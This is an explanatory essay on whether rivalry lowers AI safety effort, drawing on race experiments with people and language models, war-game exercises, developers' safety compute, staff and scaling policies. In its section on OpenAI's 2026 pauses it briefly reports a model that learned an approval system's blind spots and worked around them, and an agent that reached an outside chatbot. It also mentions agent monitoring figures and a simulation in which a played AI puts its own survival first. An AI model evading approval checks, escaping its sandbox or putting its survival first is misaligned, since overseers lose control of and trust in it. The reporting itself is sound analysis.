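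4. The player who has gone furthest wins 100 points, worth £2. Tied players get 50 each.
5. A winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the fraction of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a cap. With a cap of 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe half the time has a 30% chance of losing everything. The loser runs no such risk.

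Some pairs played with a cap of 10%, others with 60% or 90%. All players could see their rival's earlier moves, progress and accumulated risk. The researchers' formulas give the average number of points for players who never change their minds:

| Cap on the risk | Each player, both always Safe | Each player, both always Unsafe | Unsafe player against a Safe one | Safe player against an Unsafe one |
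|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At the 10% cap, always choosing Unsafe scores better whatever the rival does. At the higher caps, a player who must choose either always Safe or always Unsafe does better by matching the rival, and two Safe players do far better than two Unsafe ones. But a player who can switch between Safe and Unsafe can exploit a rival who always chooses Safe. A single Unsafe step puts that player half a step ahead for the rest of the race, which turns a tie worth 50 points into a win worth 100. In a nine-round race, that step carries only a 10% chance of a setback, even with the 90% cap.

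### What the players responded to

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time at the 10% cap, 55.8% at 60% and 56.4% at 90%. At the 90% cap, a winner who chose Unsafe that often had about an even chance of losing everything.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered the hypotheses that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that players' attitudes to risk would influence their choices. The data supported neither hypothesis. To measure attitudes to risk, they asked each person to pick one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70. People who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race.

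The higher rate at the 10% cap is weak evidence that risk matters. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how the others had played, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% at the 60% cap and 43% at the 90% cap. Once the researchers adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

The rival's previous move best predicted a player's choice. In one of the researchers' models, an Unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 2.3, which would raise a 45% chance to 65%.

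The evidence for an effect of falling behind, which the paper's title emphasises, is weaker. If both players had just chosen Safe, the one behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This effect was barely statistically significant when the analysis accounted for each player's first move (p = 0.048) and not significant otherwise (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate was the opposite, with those in the lead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. A simpler analysis that ignored such combinations found no clear effect of being ahead or behind.

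The players' choices followed the course of the race more closely than the size of the risk, and players seem to have reacted more to a rival's last move than to the score. That fits Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, in which one firm's restraint encourages the other's, although in the experiment a player's recklessness encouraged a rival's just as much.

A laboratory game can establish cause and effect because the experimenter sets the rules and can change one at a time. This experiment changed only the cap, and it ran the three caps in different months. The rivals were real people making their own decisions, so both players in a pair could have moved toward Unsafe for some other reason. The researchers describe the links with the rival's move and with position as associations, and they looked for them only after their original hypotheses had failed. A computer rival with preset moves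 would settle whether one player's recklessness causes the other's.

Even a clear answer would apply only to volunteers with a few pounds at stake. A frontier developer has investors, staff and lawyers, and can take months over a decision that these players had to make within two minutes. The game also leaves out shared danger, since a setback hurts only the winner. Players therefore had no reason to hold back out of concern for others or fear of a rival's accident.

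### The same race played by language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same two-player race against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, was close to the human average of 56%, and three Gemini models from Google ranged from 73% to 83%.

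The models also responded differently to the cap. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices for the five models with published figures at each cap; the human figures leave out the first round.

| Player | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
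| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |

Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply of all. It chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest cap and almost never at the highest.

People varied much more than any single model did. Pham and colleagues grouped every player's first five rounds by similar sequences of moves and found eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. The rival's last move was the best predictor of the next choice for people and for Claude Sonnet 5, but it barely predicted the choices of GPT-5-nano, which depended more on the gap between the players.

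The wording of the prompt could have a larger effect than all of this. The team described the executive in charge of the company in one of six ways, from very cautious to very bold. Replacing the most cautious description with the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In people, measured attitudes to risk had made no detectable difference. A description in a prompt is closer to an instruction than to a personality, so the percentages in the table describe how a model behaves with a particular prompt and are weak evidence of any lasting preference for safety.

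Some of the models may also have been unable to follow the game. When the team tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it correctly updated the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and worked out an expected payoff only 17% of the time. A model that makes such mistakes may choose Unsafe without having weighed speed against risk. The team did not report the same test for the seven models in the main comparison, some of which are much more capable.

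Some of the races had more than two players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano chose it between 84% and 87% of the time. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of players rose. These were small trials, with ten races for each combination of model, cap and number of players. The players also shared 4 points a round however many there were, so each earned less in a larger group but still lost 1 point by choosing Safe. The trials therefore cannot separate the effect of an extra rival from the effect of losing a larger share of earnings by choosing Safe.

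### Role-played races between states and companies

Strategy exercises lack this control but have a richer setting. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams play the US and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Tencent. They divide their research effort between capability and safety, negotiate with each other, and can act in secret. Gruetzemacher and three co-authors (2025) drew lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 participants, and at least 39 of the games included people working in, or training for, AI development or governance.

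When all research was public, the company teams almost always began to race. Those that aimed for the most advanced AI either ignored safety until the very end or tried to get governments to share the cost. As they approached their goal, they hurriedly moved resources into the safety research they had skipped. The argument from competition predicts this behaviour, and the players chose it without following a formula.

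The games often ended with several teams completing advanced AI on the final turn. Each team then rolled dice to find out whether its system was safe, and a single unsafe system was enough to cause a bad ending. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader, usually by hacking, to stop it from finishing. In others, the governments negotiated in the last minutes and usually failed to reach a satisfactory deal. In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, but usually at least one team with significant research capacity secretly broke the agreement. The best endings followed years of trust-building within the game and treaties with strict verification, but even then the result typically depended on a roll of the dice. Gruetzemacher does not report how many games ended well or badly.

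These observations are suggestive at best. They come from three facilitators who had helped design the game and completed written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. The facilitators had also built one of the main results into the game, in which companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early. Many participants already worried about AI risk and may have acted out the race they expected.

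Another exercise follows the pace of AI development in the *AI 2027* scenario. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes a session with a dozen players in a conference room, where each 30-minute round stood for a few months. Adler played the AI, and dice rolls determined that it would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. Chance helps to determine whether the AI is safe in both exercises, so their endings can't show how much protection a given amount of safety work would provide, though the players' decisions may show which pressures people find hard to resist.

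Some teams in *Intelligence Rising* came close to creating a single national project. Chinese companies often acted as a single unit with their government, and US companies sometimes joined a public-private partnership late in the game. These mergers removed domestic rivals, but the other country was still competing.

### The missing player without a rival

None of these studies includes a condition without a rival. The human experiment always pairs two people, the language models race in groups of two to five, and the role-played exercises involve several teams. Researchers therefore cannot measure from these studies how many of the unsafe choices rivalry causes.

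The paid race could easily be adapted for a lone player, who would follow the same rules and be certain of the prize. Extending the payoff formula to one player gives 3 points a round for Safe and 4 for Unsafe. Over nine rounds, a player who always chose Safe would earn 127 points, including the prize. One who always chose Unsafe would earn 136 without a setback, but an average of 122 at the 10% cap, 54 at 60% and 14 at 90%. A lone player who wanted the most money would therefore choose Safe every time at all three caps.

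The 10% cap would give the clearest test, because the incentives there favor Unsafe for two rivals but Safe for a lone player. People with a rival chose Unsafe 64% of the time at that cap. If lone players almost never chose it, rivalry would explain nearly all of those choices. If they chose it 32% of the time, rivalry would explain about half. If they chose it about 64% of the time, the cause would have to be something else, such as impatience, a taste for gambling or confusion about the rules, and the experiment would no longer support the argument from competition.

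Another group could play against a computer that always chose Safe. If people were as careful against it as they were alone, a restrained rival would be as good for safety as no rival, at least in this game. If they were much less careful, the chance of winning or losing would be enough by itself to make people take more risks.

In this version, a lone player who always chooses Safe gives up only 9 of a possible 136 points. To learn whether people without rivals would accept a larger alignment tax, the experimenters could deduct 3 points for each Safe move instead of 1. At the 10% cap, a lone player would then earn 109 points by always choosing Safe and an average of 122 by always choosing Unsafe, so staying safe would lower expected earnings even without a competitor.

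## How much compute and staff developers give to safety

Experiments with volunteers in a paid race can show how people respond to a rival, but the fourth step of the argument from competition is about what real companies spend. Testing that step would require data on the share of compute and staff each frontier developer gives to safety, measured in the same way over several years. Developers have published very little of this data. Anthropic has released one week of data on its compute, OpenAI's best-known figure is a promise from 2023, and most other companies gave no number when an outside organisation asked for one.

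### Staff

The most direct attempt to count safety staff is a questionnaire in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades nine AI companies. The institute asked each company to describe its technical safety teams and estimate how many full-time researchers and engineers they have, counting each person once. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai returned the questionnaire.

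Only Z.ai gave a headcount, reporting "10+" technical staff in its Safety Center, which works on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, Anthropic named four areas of work, and Meta named two teams. The published survey contains no answer from Google DeepMind to this question. Four companies did not take part, including xAI, where the index's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

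A list of teams is weak evidence of effort, since a team can have three members or fifty. Even with Z.ai's figure, we can't calculate the share of research staff who work on safety, because the answer doesn't include the company's total research staff.

### Compute

The best figure for compute comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026. It covers Anthropic's compute use from July 13 to 20, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Safety research took about 6% of the compute used for AI research and development. Its share was about 12% in the part of that work led by AI systems.

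The gap between 6% and 12% suggests that other work, probably including large training runs, lowers the overall share. For example, if AI-led work used a quarter of the research compute, safety would get only 4% of the rest.

Anthropic considers the 6% conservative because it leaves out work that improves both capability and safety, as well as the compute used to run safety classifiers. The company adds that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so its share of compute does not measure its share of effort. If safety researchers each used a quarter as much compute as other researchers, 6% of the compute would correspond to about 20% of the researchers.

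A single week is also a small sample, because a large training run that started or finished that week could change the result. According to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, for outsiders to check the figure, Anthropic would have to publish its category definitions, and someone would have to rerun the classifier on a random sample of the work it sorted.

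Safety research at Anthropic competes with other uses for the same chips. In its 2026 securities filing, the company describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use, and says that demand for compute has historically exceeded supply. Gan estimates from the filing that serving paying customers takes no more than 27% to 38% of compute spending. Anthropic therefore has some discretion over most of the spending, and serving customers does not by itself explain why safety research gets 6% of research compute instead of 12%.

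Anthropic expects its measurements to change if developers coordinate to slow down. A rise in the share of compute and staff given to safety would fit the argument that competition holds safety spending down, but so far the change is only a company's forecast about itself.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It disbanded the team, by then about 25 people, in May 2024.

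Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited about six people familiar with the team's work and reported that it never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and the team's were far smaller than the promise implied. Executives also routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between budgets. The team still did some research, including experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

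Tech Brew's summary of a later New Yorker investigation puts the team's share of compute at around 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But Leike wrote publicly when he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which supports the sources' account.

How far OpenAI fell short of its promise depends on what the promise meant. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether to expect 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% to 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Under the last schedule, a share of 1% to 2% would have been on track when OpenAI disbanded the team. In a 2024 letter, OpenAI described the promise more broadly, as committing at least 20% of the secured compute to AI safety, which would let it count work by other teams.

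The promised compute would also have shrunk as a share of OpenAI's total, because the promise covered only compute the company had secured by July 2023. OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI. At that rate, 20% of one year's spending equals about 7% of spending one year later, 2% two years later and less than 1% three years later. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise in full and still given safety a very small share of its compute by 2026.

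The episode is only weak evidence that rivalry was to blame. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but a company without competitors would also want to sell products. Kahn's sources pointed to office politics as well. In November 2023, Sutskever had voted to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Five sources said the team's problems with compute got worse after that, although another said they had existed from the beginning. When Sutskever left, the team lost the only member with enough influence to secure its share of compute.

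OpenAI now discloses more about its safety practices, but its figures do not replace the missing one. The 20% in its estimate of the compute used for monitoring is unrelated to the earlier promise, because it is measured against the inference that OpenAI monitors, not against all its compute.

In its answers to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI also cited its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which has initially committed $25 billion to health and to technical solutions to "AI resilience". In March 2026 the foundation committed to invest at least $1 billion of that within a year. Neither amount is a safety budget. OpenAI did not say in its answer how much of the money would go to each area, and AI resilience includes outside testing and industry standards as well as safety research.

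The table lists the published figures on staff and compute. "No number" means a company did not give its safety headcount in the questionnaire.

| Developer | Figure | Date | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6% of compute | July 13–20, 2026 | Safety research, as a share of AI research and development | IT之家 |
| Anthropic | 12% of compute | July 13–20, 2026 | Safety research, as a share of AI-led research and development | IT之家 |
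| Anthropic | No number | July 2026 | Four named areas of safety work | Future of Life Institute |
| OpenAI | About 1–2% of compute | 2023–24 | The Superalignment team only | Tech Brew |
| OpenAI | About 25 people | May 2024 | The Superalignment team only | Kahn |
| OpenAI | No number | July 2026 | Eight named subteams and projects | Future of Life Institute |
| Google DeepMind | No number | July 2026 | No answer about its teams | Future of Life Institute |
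| Meta | No number | July 2026 | Two named teams | Future of Life Institute |
| Z.ai | "10+" people | July 2026 | One team working on product safety | Future of Life Institute |
| xAI | No evidence of a meaningful team | July 2026 | Reviewers' judgement; xAI did not answer | Future of Life Institute |

The rows can't be used to rank the developers, because Anthropic's 6% covers safety research across the whole company in 2026, while OpenAI's 1% to 2% covers one team in 2024. OpenAI had other people working on safety at the time, so its total was higher by an unknown amount.

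### What counts as safety work

Much of the work that makes a model safer also makes it a better product, as training from human ratings did for InstructGPT. The Future of Life Institute gives such training as an example of product safety, so a company could include the engineers who do it in its safety headcount. Anthropic excludes work that serves both purposes from its compute figure. A company that used 6% of its research compute purely for safety and another 10% for safety work that also improved capability could accurately report a safety share of either 6% or 16%.

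An independent classification would make such figures easier to compare. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job with its purpose, the model involved, and the type and hours of the chips it used. The chip type matters because an old chip does much less computation in an hour than a new one. A simple count of chip-hours would therefore overstate the compute available to a team confined to the oldest hardware, as Superalignment reportedly was.

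Dean and Larsen illustrate their method with a hypothetical company that puts 66% of its compute into capability research, or 20% if it slows down. The method is mainly meant to separate capability work from everything else, including serving customers, so it would not by itself show how much compute goes to safety. Dean and Larsen think extra checks could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the error could be larger than all the compute Anthropic uses for safety research.

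A developer that runs more agents needs more compute to monitor them, whether or not it learns anything new about alignment. In August 2026 Anthropic's live monitoring covered more than a billion decisions by its agents and blocked about 0.002% of them, or some 20,000 actions, according to IT之家. Another system, which reviews completed work, flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and passed about 50 of them to people. Monitoring protects the company now, but it is different from research into how to align the next model. A safety share that combined monitoring and research could rise just because customers and staff were using more agents.

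A developer can also move staff from one type of safety research to another without changing its safety headcount. After Superalignment ended, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that Kahn summarises as more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on making future ones safe. Headcounts also go out of date quickly. By late August 2024, Fortune (2024) had named eight more researchers who had left OpenAI since Sutskever and Leike resigned in May, including the cofounder John Schulman.

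Headcounts may also soon be a poor measure of safety effort because AI agents are doing more of the work. Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. When agents do a large part of the work, a safety team of 20 people with plenty of compute may achieve more than a team of 50 without it. Denying a team chips would then limit it much as denying it new hires would, and compute would be the better measure of effort.

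Publications are easier to count than staff or compute, but a company decides which of its results to publish. If a developer has 100 research projects, 10 of them on safety, and publishes eight of the safety projects but only 12 of the others to protect its lead, safety makes up 40% of its papers and 10% of its research. Rivalry could therefore raise the safety share of a company's publications, because competitors most want to copy capability results. The number of safety publications can also rise without any additional research if a company changes its publishing habits. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had sped up its sharing of unfinished safety research, partly through a blog that it launched in December.

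### Shares of what?

Recent race models use a safety share of 5%. Gan labels this figure an assumption, so it doesn't confirm Anthropic's 6%. The two percentages also have different denominators. Gan's 5% is a share of all compute, including the 45% that serves customers, while Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute. In Gan's model, safety gets about 9% of the 55% that goes to research of any kind, which is one and a half times Anthropic's share. If safety got only 6% of that research compute, its share of all compute would be 3.3%.

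In Gan's model, cutting the safety share of compute from 5% to 3.3% slows safety learning by only about 9%. At the 5% share, half of the learning requires no dedicated compute, because it comes from studying models the developer has already deployed. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. But the even split and the square root are assumptions too, so the result cannot show that a low safety share is harmless in reality.

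Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks. He gives no number, and those efforts include informing the public as well as research. The 6% figure covers only research compute, so it can't be used to confirm or contradict his claim. Gan cites a 2024 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that at least a third of AI research and development budgets should go to safety and ethical use. The 6% is less than a fifth of that, but budgets also cover salaries, and safety may account for a much higher share of Anthropic's salaries than of its compute.

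### A falling share can hide a rising total

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, according to Josh You, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. When spending grows this fast, a company can sharply cut the share that goes to safety and still spend much more on safety than before.

As a rough estimate, Anthropic currently spends about 4% of its compute budget, or $1.6 billion a year, on safety research. This assumes that research and development gets all of the 62% to 73% of compute spending left after the highest estimates for serving paying customers, and that safety gets 6% of that remainder. The estimate could be too high, because some of the remainder goes to other internal uses, or too low, because the 6% excludes work that serves both safety and another purpose. Anthropic's safety share in 2023 is unknown,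 so the 30% in the table is an invented figure, chosen to make the fall steep.

| | 2023 | Late 2026, yearly rate | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute spending | $433 million | $40 billion | 92 times |
| Safety share | 30% (invented) | 4% (rough estimate) | |
| Safety compute | $130 million | $1.6 billion | 12 times |
| Everything else | $303 million | $38.4 billion | 127 times |

In this example, the safety share falls by almost nine tenths while spending on safety rises twelvefold. The invented starting point hardly affects the conclusion, because $1.6 billion is nearly four times what Anthropic would have spent on safety in 2023 even if it had devoted all its compute to it.

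Whether the total or the share matters more depends on whether the safety tax shrinks or persists as AI improves. If one lasting solution is enough, the twelvefold increase brings it closer and the falling share is not a concern. If safety work has to keep up with capability work, the falling share is a concern, because capability and other uses grew ten times as fast in the example.

The same distinction complicates any comparison with a lone developer. If three companies that each spent $1 billion a year on safety merged, their combined safety budget would be $3 billion and the share spent on safety would not change. But the merged company might decide it no longer needed three teams to solve the same problem separately. If it cut two of them and reduced its safety budget to $2 billion, its safety share would fall by a third even if its research achieved as much as before. Someone who looked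 only at the share would conclude that losing its competitors had made the company less careful.

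## Whether safety effort follows competitive position

Developers reveal little about their safety budgets, but outsiders can see some of what they do. If rivalry reduces safety effort, a developer with a comfortable lead should take more care than one that is behind, and less care when its lead shrinks. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety level also rises in proportion to its lead.

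### Nine companies in mid-2026

The broadest independent rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to June 3. Anthropic scored 2.66 out of 4, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index* reported that xAI and DeepSeek were near the bottom, with 0.65 and 0.47.

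A rough grouping by competitive position is enough for a first comparison. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) calls Anthropic and OpenAI the two leading AI labs. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, puts those two in a top four with Google and xAI.

| Competitive position | Companies and their places in the safety index |
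|---|---|
| Leading pair | Anthropic (1st), OpenAI (2nd) |
| Rest of the top four | Google DeepMind (3rd), xAI (7th) |
| Others | Meta (4th), Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud (5th and 6th), DeepSeek (8th), Mistral (9th) |

The company in the stronger position has the better safety rating in 21 of the 24 possible pairs of companies from different rows. The three exceptions all involve xAI, which ranks below Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

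This pattern fits the prediction well, but it could also arise if rivalry had no effect. More capable models are more dangerous, and several developers tie their safeguards to capability, so the leaders have to introduce stricter measures first. The index also gives credit for published policies and test results, which rich companies can produce more easily.

A developer can also rank high without having a long lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two developers who are nearly tied both take large risks, however far ahead of everyone else they are. Anthropic and OpenAI are each other's closest rivals, and they have the two best safety ratings.

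The index's rankings changed within months in ways that competitive position does not obviously explain. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported the same top three, followed by xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. By the summer, Meta had risen from sixth to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. The institute credited Meta with a more detailed safety framework, and noted that five companies, including Meta, had published or updated theirs as US and European compliance deadlines approached. It attributed much of Z.ai's rating to Chinese regulation. For companies behind the leaders, law therefore explains some of the ratings at least as well as rivalry does.

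The leaders look worse when judged by their published promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the four highest-rated companies, had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to dangerous limits. Some cited what competitors might do. Most of the lower-rated companies had no full safety framework, so they had few commitments to weaken.

### Models held back in 2022 and 2023

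Following one company over time removes some of these differences, because its founders, home country and general attitude to risk stay roughly the same. The earliest cases predate the current race. Anthropic trained its first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to customers in March 2023, a few months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Its essay *Core Views on AI Safety* explained that the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about seven months testing and refining it before release.

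Both cases fit the prediction. OpenAI delayed GPT-4 when no competitor had released anything comparable, and Anthropic stopped holding back once a rival had. But Anthropic was a young company with no established product to sell, and OpenAI needed some of those seven months to make GPT-4 useful. By Leike's estimate, GPT-3 took about nine months to get from training to an aligned product, without any decision to hold it back.

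### Clauses that mention rivals

Developers later made allowances in their safety policies for what rivals might do. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, said the company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless scale-up by a clearly bad actor. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the second version, from October 2024, broadened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

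OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, which allows it to adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

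A developer without competitors would have no use for a clause that lets it relax a safeguard when a competitor's model lacks one, and accidents, laws and stock listings don't explain why a company would write it. But a developer could reasonably relax a safeguard even if it did not care about market share, because refusing to give criminals dangerous help protects fewer people if they can already get the same help from a competitor's model.

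A clause also shows only what a company has reserved the right to do. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it said it feared that responsible developers would pause while careless ones continued, but that this had not yet happened.

### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped that commitment. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

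Williams and Freund, who work on AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, point out that under its old policy, Anthropic promised strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did not match them. Under the new policy, it promises weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. For example, protection against theft of model weights by state-level attackers is now a recommendation for the industry, but Anthropic did not remove any protection already in place.

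An appendix applies the argument from competition almost word for word. It covers three situations:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has, or will soon have, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The obligation ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
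- **Competitors are careful.** If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will delay until it matches or exceeds their precautions.
- **A competitor finds a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

A critique titled *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that the appendix leaves out the most likely situation, in which a strong competitor has worse safeguards and Anthropic has no significant lead. In April Anthropic added that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, and in the July version it said it would "strongly consider" doing so, but neither addition requires it to pause.

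Rivalry is the best single explanation for Anthropic's easing of its AI safety restrictions. Firstpost reported that Anthropic told Business Insider the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

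Some of the other reasons would also apply to a lone developer. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high. Anthropic also cited RAND's judgement that the strictest standard of security for model weights is "currently not possible". The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force it to pause. A monopolist would have the same reason if pausing reduced its income.

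Anthropic did not loosen its conduct as much as its promise. In April it withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* links this decision to concerns about cybersecurity and misuse. The model had just achieved a perfect score on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. When Anthropic released a safer version in June, an executive described the company as "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

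But a company can keep a model from the public and still use it to get ahead. In August, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased system called Model 2, which was more capable than its strongest released model, Claude Mythos 5 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). On a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 50.3%. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) lists possible reasons for not releasing it, including danger, a worry about accelerating other developers, and specialisation for internal work. The worry about accelerating others could come from concern for safety or from a wish to protect a lead, and either motive would lead a company to withhold the model.

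### OpenAI pauses while its rival continues

OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026 are harder to reconcile with the argument from competition. In July, OpenAI stopped using a new model internally after the model learned an approval system's blind spots and worked around them. After the break-in at Hugging Face the same month, OpenAI halted its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time the company had paused any development over safety.

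Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, was not slowing down with it. On August 14, Anthropic published a risk report disclosing Model 2, which was stronger than any model it had released, and said that its most capable models did not require a pause as long as the safeguards in the report were followed. On August 18, OpenAI announced its pause and said that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It restarted that run on August 28. OpenAI therefore held back the run for at least two weeks knowing that Anthropic had a stronger model and saw no need to stop.

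New evidence of danger best explains OpenAI's new urgency. The company gave two reasons for it, the break-in and early signs that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It told reporters that the measures were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but it had a strong reason to avoid appearing to act only after an accident. It had also committed in its framework to pause at the Critical level.

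Several other pressures pointed in the same direction:

- **Staff.** OpenAI had recently lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and two other people who had led safety or alignment teams. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause.
- **Law.** In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a framework explaining how its practices met new requirements in California and the European Union. Its models also faced a voluntary federal review. Both made it riskier to ignore its own policy, although neither is known to have required the pause.
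- **Public pressure.** The break-in alarmed people well beyond the industry. This explains why OpenAI publicised the pause better than why it stopped work in its research clusters immediately after the incident.
- **A stock listing.** A company about to sell shares wants to show rapid growth, but it also wants to avoid another accident. In September, Altman said OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do, as Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported. The planned listing evidently did not prevent caution, and may have encouraged it.

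The pause contradicts the simple version of the argument, in which no competitor can take a precaution that would set it back. Martin describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where both would benefit if both held back, but each does better individually by not holding back. He says neither wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. Yet OpenAI had slowed down a month earlier without any such assurance.

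It does not contradict the more careful race models. In Gan's model of a three-way race, a developer loses about 1.3% of its value by delaying two weeks, and it accepts that loss if it learns that the danger is much greater than it had thought. In Fudenberg and Koh's high-risk case, a leader may also slow down alone. On this reading, rivalry still limits how long OpenAI would wait, and Freedman expected market pressure to help determine how long such efforts last.

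After the pause, OpenAI also adopted safeguards that could drive customers to competitors. It warned that Astra's safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, and that the safeguards at launch would inconvenience users more than it ultimately intended.

The second pause, from September 20 to October 1, is easier to explain, because OpenAI began it right after an agent reached an outside chatbot.

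### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

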